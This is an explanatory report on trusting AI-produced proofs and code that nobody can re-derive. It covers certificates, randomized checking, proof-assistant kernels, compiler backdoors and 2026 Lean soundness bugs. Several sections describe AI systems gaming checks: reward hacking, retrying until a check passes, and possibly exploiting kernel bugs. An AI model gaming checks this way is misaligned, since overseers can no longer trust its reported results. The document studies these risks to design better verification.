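# Relying on AI-generated research and code that people cannot fully re-check

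## What it means to rely on work nobody has redone

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and research papers faster than people can read them. Anyone who wants to use this work has to decide whether to accept it without redoing it, and on what grounds. Scientists and engineers have always had to make this decision when building on other people's results, but never for so much material.

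In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no paper came with it. Apart from a four-page note, Alpöge released only source code for Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Six weeks earlier, the company OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day and withdrawn three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In ordinary software,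 Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

Reading all of this is not a realistic answer. Suppose that a careful reader gets through 100 lines of formal proof an hour. (The figure is an assumption, and real speeds will vary a good deal with the material.) Then

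17,000,000 lines ÷ 100 lines per hour = 170,000 hours,

which at 2,000 working hours a year comes to 85 working years. A reader ten times as fast would still need eight and a half. The Bun program, at the same 100 lines an hour, would occupy one person for 5,350 hours, or more than two and a half years, against the 11 days it took to produce. Eighty-five people could divide the Riemann proof among themselves and finish in a year, but then none of them would have read the proof. Each would have read one part in 85 and would be taking the word of 84 others for the rest.

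One independent checking program checked the whole Riemann proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Anyone who accepts the proof because of that run, without reading it, is relying on the program and the people who ran it.

### Re-derivation, checking and testimony

Re-derivation means checking a result by doing the work again. If a program has sorted a million invoices by date, for example, someone who receives the list could check it by sorting the invoices again and comparing the two lists.

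A checker examines the result, or something that came with it, without repeating the work that produced it. For the sorted list of a million invoices, a checker could go down the list once to confirm that no invoice has an earlier date than the one above it, and also confirm that the list holds the same invoices as the original pile. Checking the dates takes 999,999 comparisons. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of entries needs about 18.5 million in the worst case, so checking the order takes far less work than producing it. Checking is often easier in this way, but that isn't guaranteed.

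Relying on testimony means accepting the result because of who or what vouches for it. The office files the list because the clerk says it is in order and the clerk is usually right.

In practice the three overlap. The Lean and Mathlib communities (the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics) wrote that dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof file. Those people did some checking themselves, while a mathematician who reads the statement and believes it is relying on testimony about that checking. This is reasonable, but the strength of the testimony depends on the honesty and competence of strangers as well as on Lean.

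People rely on work they haven't redone without AI, too. They use calculators, compilers (which translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can execute) and colleagues' measurements, and redo almost none of the work. The justification differs in each case. A calculator performs a few fixed operations whose answers people can check by other means. A compiler is too complicated for most of its users to inspect, but a great many people run very different programs through it, so its mistakes have many chances to be noticed. A colleague can answer questions and show their notebook, and could lose their reputation over bad work.

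It is not obvious which of these an AI system most resembles. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) compare it with a laboratory analyser, which a laboratory validates against reference standards and then uses without re-checking each measurement. They add that this works only because the task is fixed and the validation data represent it. An AI agent doing research (a system that plans its own steps and runs other software) receives a different task with every call, and they regard its validation as an open question.

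### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) usefully distinguishes three things that the phrase "it passed the check" obscures. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is what someone runs or checks, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script, a test suite or a simulation model. The verdict is what the checking tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

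For the sorting program, the claim is that it puts any pile of invoices in date order. The artefact might be a formal theorem about the program, in which case the verdict is the proof assistant's report that the theorem's proof is valid. Errors can enter in two places.

One gap is between the claim and the artefact. Suppose the claim is that a program sorts invoices by date, but the formal theorem requires only that the dates in the output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this theorem, so the proof assistant correctly accepts the proof, even though the program is useless. The theorem omits the requirement that the output contain the same invoices as the input. Checking the proof, however carefully, does not establish whether the artefact matches the claim, which is the question of fidelity.

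Checking can also fail between the artefact and the verdict. Suppose the office checks the finished list with a simple script, but a mistake in the script makes it stop one entry early. If the last two invoices are in the wrong order, the script still reports "sorted". The office chose the right test, but the script carried it out incorrectly.

Eigner and colleagues argue that a validated tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable but does nothing for the step from claim to artefact. A statistical script can run without error on a different subset of the data from the one the paper describes. Programs have the same problem. Eigner and colleagues report that when researchers made the tests in a standard benchmark for AI-written code more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed. The original verdicts were accurate for the original tests,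 but those tests covered too little of the requirement.

Engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what a program or theorem is supposed to satisfy. Validation means checking that the specification is right for the purpose, and it can fail even when claim, artefact and verdict all agree. Suppose someone repairs the faulty theorem so that it requires the same invoices, ordered by issue date, and the program provably meets this requirement. Verification has succeeded, but if the office wanted the list to chase late payers, the invoices should have been ordered by the date payment was due, so validation fails.

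A false acceptance occurs when a checker passes a result that is wrong by the specification the checker works from. A checker is sound if it never does this. The script that stops one entry early is unsound, even if it has been right about every list so far. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a checker that rejects every list is sound, so people want a sound checker that also accepts most of the good results. Wrongly rejecting a list takes up some of the office's time, but wrongly accepting one puts a wrong list into use.

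### Grounds for trust

Seven kinds of ground can support reliance on a result that nobody has re-derived.

- A certificate is extra output that lets someone confirm an answer with much less work than finding it took, for instance a table that records which invoice from the original pile went to each place in the sorted list.
- A small trusted checker is a program short enough for people to examine closely, which accepts or rejects the output of a much larger program that nobody then has to trust.
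- Approval of a tool moves the scrutiny from each sorted list to the sorting program, which engineers examine for a stated range of uses and afterwards rely on within that range.
- A track record is a count of past results and of the errors that came to light among them, and it bears on the next list only so far as the next list resembles the earlier ones.
- Independent agreement exists when separately built programs return the same list, and it is worth less the likelier they are to share a mistake.
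- Tests and human review look at a sample, such as a few piles whose right order the tester already knows and the parts of the code that seem most likely to go wrong.
- Experiment compares a result with the world, and claims about nature depend on it in the end, however good the software behind them.

People usually combine several of these grounds. The case for the Riemann proof rests on small checkers, on agreement among checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, and on experts who had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Vetting the statement matters because most of the other grounds can't establish that the checkers tested the right thing. For example, ten programs that all sort invoices by the wrong date can still agree on the order.

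### What changes when an AI system produces the work

Until recently, the work of writing a paper also limited how many papers there were to check. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals publish them, relied on that limit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent submissions, and volunteer moderators restrained people who were well above it. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and happened largely before AI tools were in common use, so AI cannot account for all of the growth, but the second doubling took only two years. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed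 out that the limit applies to the person who submits, so large collaborations can take turns. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported 42,000 submissions that month.

AI has also reduced the effort of producing results more than the effort of refereeing each manuscript. According to OpenAI, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

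Errors in AI-written work are also harder to see. Readers have long used the surface of a text as a quick first check, because an author who misuses standard terms has probably made worse mistakes elsewhere. A language model uses the terms correctly whether or not the argument holds. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. References can also look right and be wrong. Lotz and Wenzel report that models with web search seldom invent sources any more, but that in roughly a quarter to a half of their citations, the source exists and fits the topic but does not support the particular claim. A reader who only confirms that the source exists will miss this. Lotz and Wenzel also cite people's well-documented tendency to confirm automated decisions rather than question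 them, which psychologists call automation complacency.

A reader puzzled by a human author's work can write to the author and ask about it. This is harder with the September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous agents produced it under the direction of mathematicians at OpenAI, and it is hard to identify which agent to ask. Asking the model is a poor substitute because, as Lotz and Wenzel note, a model's explanations do not reliably reflect how it arrived at an output, and the full records of its steps are usually too long for anyone to review. A central objection in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. The statement also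 held that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities responded within a day that they had full confidence in the proof, on grounds that do not depend on its having an author, but their response did not resolve the objection about responsibility.

The last difference, probably the most serious for the theory of checking, is that an AI system can produce attempts until one passes, and its developers may have trained it on whether its attempts pass. Suppose a programmer who submits a single wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it past a check. A system that submits up to a thousand wrong programs, stopping when one passes, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting one through, if the check errs independently on each attempt. The check is no worse than before, but the error rate measured on single honest attempts no longer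 gives the chance that a wrong program gets through. Training can increase that chance further, because the system may learn where the check is weak. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means satisfying the test or score without doing the task that people intended. A simple example is a sorting program that has stored the right answers to the fifty test piles and sorts nothing else.

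A sound checker never accepts a wrong artefact, so even a thousand attempts won't get one past it. But repeated attempts can still introduce errors in the earlier step, when a claim is turned into an artefact to be checked. Eigner and colleagues, drawing on work by Bastounis and colleagues, describe an AI system that translates a mathematician's argument into Lean and keeps revising the translation until Lean accepts it. This process rewards replacing the argument with a different one as much as translating it. The checker's soundness can also be in doubt. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that some people treat Lean's acceptance as final, while others dismiss it because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems will reward hack. The post rejects both positions. It argues that Lean's acceptance is important evidence,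 but that when an AI system wrote the code, people have to run some further tests before they can use it, and that nobody had yet done so for many of the OpenAI manuscripts.

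## Checking an answer without repeating the work

Someone can test whether 1,022,117 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first prime that divides it evenly is 1,009, the 169th prime, so the search takes 169 divisions. The factors 1,009 and 1,013 are a certificate that the number isn't prime, because anyone who has them can confirm it with one multiplication.

The gap between searching and multiplying widens as the numbers grow. Two extra digits make this search up to ten times as long but add only a little work to the multiplication. Much better search methods exist, but RSA encryption relies on even those being far slower than multiplication for numbers of several hundred digits.

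### Freivalds' test

Checking an answer can require little computation even when the producer supplies only the answer. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for products of matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method, you pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply their corresponding entries and add up the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, or n³ in all. Freivalds's test checks a claim that a matrix C equals AB in four steps.

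1. Toss a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives another column, and multiply A by that column to get A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ anywhere. If they agree, toss new coins and repeat, or stop and accept.

The saving comes from the brackets. (AB)r and A(Br) are always equal, but computing the second never involves multiplying two matrices together.

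As a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the producer's C has 51 in place of 50. If the coins give r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), but Cr = (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the test misses the error. The test catches the error for two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

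A wrong matrix has at most an even chance of passing each round. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. C passes only if every row of Dr is zero. Suppose all the coins except the j-th have landed. Row i of Dr will then be some number s if the last coin gives 0, and s plus the non-zero entry if it gives 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. A wrong matrix therefore has at most a 1 in 2^20 (1 in 1,048,576) chance of passing twenty rounds with fresh coins, while a correct matrix always passes.

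For n = 10,000, recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications. Twenty rounds take about 6 × 10^9, less than a hundredth of the number needed to recompute the product.

Some methods are faster than the schoolbook one, but there is now a proven limit to their speed. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's November 2026 result implies that any arithmetic procedure for the product needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10^8, only a little more than one round of the test takes, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee much of a saving at this size. But the work in a round grows as n², so the gap is certain to widen as matrices get larger. For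 most problems, people believe that checking an answer takes less work than finding it but can't prove it.

Freivalds' guarantee requires exact numbers, since rounding errors can make the two sides differ slightly even when C is right. The producer must also hand over C before anyone tosses the coins, because a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. Repeated attempts matter too, because the test can accept a wrong matrix. A producer who submitted a million wrong matrices could have up to a 61% chance of getting at least one past twenty rounds. Forty rounds would reduce that chance to below one in a million, for twice the work.

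### Programs that supply their own evidence

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made this kind of checking a general subject. They mainly studied how to check the output of ordinary programs without changing them. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) want programmers to change the programs to make their output easier to check. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness, or certificate, w. A checker then accepts y only if w proves that it is the right output for x. McConnell and colleagues want the checker to be simple, and they also want the user to be able to see easily why w proves the answer.

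One of their examples amounts to a seating problem. An organiser wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If a seating exists, the program returns it, and the organiser goes down the list of quarrels to confirm that each one is split between the tables. If none exists, the program returns a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. In a ring of five, for example, the fifth guest has quarrelled with the first. The guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which five people can't do. The organiser only has to confirm that the five quarrels are on the list. A theorem guarantees that such a ring exists whenever no seating works, but the organiser doesn't need to know this.

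Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher got the idea from a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. LEDA's program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without lines crossing contained an error that was found only after years of intensive use, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. The two then reworked the library. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes the certifying version of the program, which returns either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible. A wrong answer now goes unnoticed only if the checker also fails on the same case.

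Certificates can also accompany code. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, the person who will run a program first publishes a safety rule, for example that the program must never read outside the memory allotted to it. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program what must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the rule. The proof covers only the published rule, so it does not show whether the program is useful.

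Translation validation does something similar for compilers. Proving that a compiler will translate every program correctly is a huge task, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each run instead. After each translation, a separate tool tries to prove that the output behaves like the source. If the compiler has replaced "multiply by 8" with "shift three binary places to the left", the tool has to show that both give the same result for every value that can occur in the program. No tool can decide in all cases whether two programs are equivalent, so validators reject some correct translations.

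An AI system that rewrites a program in another language, as Claude did with Bun, is also translating. But validators generally match the output to the source piece by piece, which is probably much harder when the rewrite has reorganised the program.

### Why the producer drops out of the argument

A sound checker never accepts a wrong output, so its acceptance establishes the result no matter who produced it, how, or why, even if the producer was careless or dishonest. Eigner and colleagues make the same point about solvers and language models: an error in these untrusted tools can make a check fail, but it can't make a false statement pass.

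Cook remarks in *Automation and Validation* that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if we could identify the other 10%. With a checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, even a system that is right only 10% of the time would be enough. It would need ten attempts on average instead of just over one, but its accepted answers would be equally reliable.

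A bad producer can still do some harm by wasting the checker's time or by correctly answering an easier question than the one people asked. Rejection is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong because, as McConnell and colleagues note, the answer may be correct and only the witness faulty.

In October 2026 outsiders could confirm an AI-assisted discovery without repeating the work behind it. The discovery concerned elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures. The curves depend on 160-bit "seeds" that the National Security Agency (NSA) had provided without explanation, and some people suspected the NSA of choosing them to plant a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds came from timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, tested the claim by writing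 his own version of the procedure. For the curve P-256, the procedure starts a standard random number generator with the number 871696354, which represents a moment in August 1997, and splits the output into 20-byte blocks. The 1,842nd block is the published seed.

The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 10,000 blocks for each second would give about 6 × 10^11 candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible seeds, so the chance that any candidate would match an unrelated seed is below one in 10^36. Readers can accept this without trusting Anthropic or Claude. However, the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones.

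Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find another easily checked object, an elliptic curve of rank at least 31. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the curve's rational points (those whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions), apart from at most a finite set. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29, while Alpöge and Howell presented curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 points under the heading "Witness". Anyone can substitute each point into the equation to check that it lies on the curve, and then compute the regulator, a quantity that is zero if the points are not independent and is about 5.5 × 10^39 for these points.

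A new method is harder to check than a list of points. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^(9/4) operations, but the proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then proved the result again with an explicit algorithm, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave one. But Pass notes that the constants in his algorithm are enormous, so nobody will confirm its speed by running it on real matrices. Confidence in the result comes from people proving it again, which took far more work than checking a certificate would.

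### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

The certificates so far have been small enough to print, but some are too large for anyone to read. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, and the question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

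The first half has a simple certificate, a list of colours, which a computer can check in a second. Proving the second half requires showing that all 2^7825 colourings fail. Heule and colleagues turned the problem into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each number, split it into a million cases and had a solver refute each one. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time. The solver recorded its reasoning in steps that a much simpler program could check, and the record came to almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 2,000 characters a minute, day and night, would need about 190,000 years to read it.

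Heule and colleagues found part of a reason that people can follow. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot take either colour. But the evidence that these four numbers must be coloured this way is again a computation.

This certificate saves little work. The result took 35,000 processor hours to find, and checking the full record takes about 16,000. The record is too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate it in another 13,000 hours. Anyone starting from that file therefore needs about 29,000 hours to check the result.

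*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second, later check of all million cases, which took even more computing time and used a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. Rebuilding the solver's proof took 508 processor days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The researchers were willing to spend five times as long on checking as on solving because they then did not have to trust the solver. They still had to assume that the logical formula correctly represented the mathematical question, but Heule and colleagues' program for writing the formula was only 19 lines long, so people could read it.

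### Claims with no short certificate

The triples result combines a claim that something exists, which an example can prove, with a claim that something does not exist, which no example can prove. The same difference arises with elliptic curves. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent points on the record curve found by Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, which show that its rank is at least 32. Proving that the rank is exactly 32 would require ruling out a 33rd independent point, and theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that this step depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

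Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, makes the contrast exact. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A question belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" has such a certificate. The general form of the colouring problem is whether, for a given list of triples, the numbers can be coloured so that no triple is all one colour. This question is among the hardest in NP, and if every "no" to it had such a certificate, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

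Some claims that something does not exist do have short certificates. The odd ring of quarrels proves that no seating exists. A number is prime if it has no smaller factor except 1, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. In both cases, mathematicians found a structure that exists exactly when the seating or the factor does not. For the colouring problem, nobody knows of such a structure that is always short.

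McConnell and colleagues prove that every algorithm can be made certifying in a weak sense without much loss of speed. But they call the construction artificial, and it requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which people usually lack.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. Checking the sum of a million numbers, for example, more or less means adding them up again. The belief that finding is harder for NP as a whole rests on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. If P and NP were equal, a computer could find certificates quickly as well as check them, in this loose sense of "quickly". Theorems from the 1970s show that some questions a computer can answer, given enough time, have no short certificates for their "yes" answers.

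Checkers can do more if they can ask questions. Suppose a producer claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, shows the producer the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful enough producer can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the producer can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Around 1990 researchers showed that such exchanges, called interactive proofs, exist for everything in co-NP and a good deal beyond. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge draw on this theory.

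However, the producer may need an impossible amount of computing power to answer. The exchange also convinces only someone who knows that the questions were random and secret, since two people working together could fake the record. This makes it less useful than a certificate that anyone can check later.

Probabilistically checkable proofs reduce how much of a proof the checker has to read. A theorem from 1992 shows that a producer can rewrite any conventional formal proof so that a checker, after reading a few randomly chosen bits, has a good chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the check increases that chance, as in Freivalds' test. In principle this would work for the 200-terabyte proof too, but the producer would first have to find the ordinary proof and then write out a longer version.

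People who rely on AI-written code run into the same limit. An input that triggers a security hole is a certificate that the program has one, but testing a million harmless inputs doesn't establish that no input triggers a hole. Proof-carrying code can rule out the kinds of hole that the safety rule covers, if the producer can find the proof.

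## What must still be trusted when a program does the checking

A formal proof that a program has no security hole, or that a conjecture is true, is only as reliable as the program that checks it. The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. If an office uses a script to check that a list of invoices is sorted, the trusted base includes the script, the software and processor that run it, and the step that loads the list, which might load last month's file by mistake. It does not include the program that sorted the invoices, because a working script would detect that program's sorting mistakes.

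Nobody can eliminate the trusted base, so designers of checkers try to keep it small and build it from parts that people can examine or replace.

### How a proof assistant confines the decision to a kernel

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large program. Its users write short commands, and parts of the program search for the steps that the commands leave out. Those parts are complicated and contain mistakes. Users don't have to trust them, because Lean has them produce a proof term, an expression that spells out every step, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks that term against the rules of the logic.

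For example, a proof term for the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two in the opposite order. The kernel works out what the function returns and compares this with the statement. If a faulty search had produced a function that returns the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject it because it has a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

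A proof term is data, so anyone can save it in a file and have a different kernel check it on another computer. The file can be large. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up about 61.6 gigabytes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a proof assistant doesn't have to store proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF in which "theorem" is an abstract type, meaning a kind of value that only a few functions in the kernel can create. Each function implements one rule of inference. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program can pass theorems around and call these functions, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem in any other way. Every theorem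 is therefore correct when the kernel creates it, and the system can discard the steps that led to it. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design.

The LCF design saves a lot of memory, but repeating a check usually means rerunning the original proof script in the same system. The script is itself a program, and someone who receives millions of lines from an AI system may not want to run them. By contrast, an exported proof term does nothing until a checker reads it.

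### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Even a kernel short enough to read can behave differently from its source code, because a compiler has to translate that code before a computer can run it. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how this could go wrong.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this source once and then restores the clean source. Every later version of the compiler built with the altered one carries both alterations, but no source code shows them. The same trick could make a compiler recognise a proof checker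 and add an instruction to accept a particular false theorem.

In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler worked out a reply he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler with a different origin and the source code of the suspect compiler.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler, whose instructions differ from the suspect's but which should behave as the source describes.
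2. Compile the same source again with this new compiler.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler, which its makers built by compiling the same source with itself.

Two compilers that follow the same source should produce identical output from identical input. The two files therefore match if the suspect is clean and differ if it carries Thompson's alterations, unless the second compiler carries alterations with the same effect. The second compiler can have many other faults, so the method requires much less than complete trust in it. Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he had deliberately corrupted.

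A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, if compiling the same source always gives the same output. The source code can still be wrong, and ordinary mistakes in source code caused the trouble in 2026.

### False proofs that kernels accepted

For many years people found very few bugs that let Lean accept a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs. AI systems were also writing larger and larger proofs that year, which made people wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug when the real proof was too hard. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this without being asked to. People working with AI models also found proofs of falsehood in Rocq, another proof assistant with a large kernel.

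On 22 July Lean's maintainers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) played down the danger because an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which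 every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

The bug concerned nested definitions, in which a new data type is defined using another type that contains it. A tree, for instance, can be defined as a value together with a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form and then checks that form. If the original contained a parameter that the rest of the definition never used, the rewriting dropped it, so the kernel never checked what was there.

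nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated gap. In another kind of expression, it did not confirm the name of the type involved. The Collatz proof worked because what it put in the place that Lean skipped was something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its repair came a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's own bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

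An ordinary Lean user would not have encountered the bug, because other parts of Lean catch the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Some people therefore suggested preventing programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, rejected this because an attacker could also write the compiled files by hand, and because if the kernel relied on other software to filter its input, that software would have to be trusted too.

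Even when the kernel is sound, what a user sees on the screen can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean cut up strings of text. The bug made Lean 4.33.1 display its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines.

### Whether a second checker helps

Two days before de Moura's postmortem, Paulson, who created Isabelle, criticized stored proofs in light of the Collatz episode. He compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that doesn't work when the first car breaks down. Supporters of stored proofs say that an independent program can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and now nanoda had failed too.

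Paulson's more basic complaint is about what Lean's kernel contains. In HOL Light and Isabelle, programmers construct new data types and recursive functions from a few axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build much of this machinery into the kernel, and several of their bugs have been in it. The Collatz bug was one of these, which supports his complaint.

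De Moura concluded from the same episode that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, and users who might receive malicious proofs should update nanoda too. De Moura also had newer evidence from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

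Selsam's results answer part of Paulson's objection, since they are kernel errors that an independent checker detected. But they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show a second checker stopping a false theorem that someone had believed. Paulson is right that there is little record of that happening, but this would also be true if false proofs had seldom got past kernels, as Breitner describes.

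The case for a second checker is stronger when an AI system can make many attempts. A bug in one kernel is enough to get an invalid proof past a single checker, but with two kernels the system needs an invalid proof that both accept, which is harder to find if their bugs are unrelated. The section on agreement between checkers discusses how far separately written programs fail independently. Paulson's advice and de Moura's are also compatible. Arthur Adjedj has been simplifying the logic that Lean's kernel implements, which should leave less room for mistakes in every checker.

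### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October 2026, Lean began to include a command that rechecks a finished project. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the command exports the proofs and runs the official kernel on the exported file, inside a sandbox that limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer. A "paranoid" setting adds nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer.

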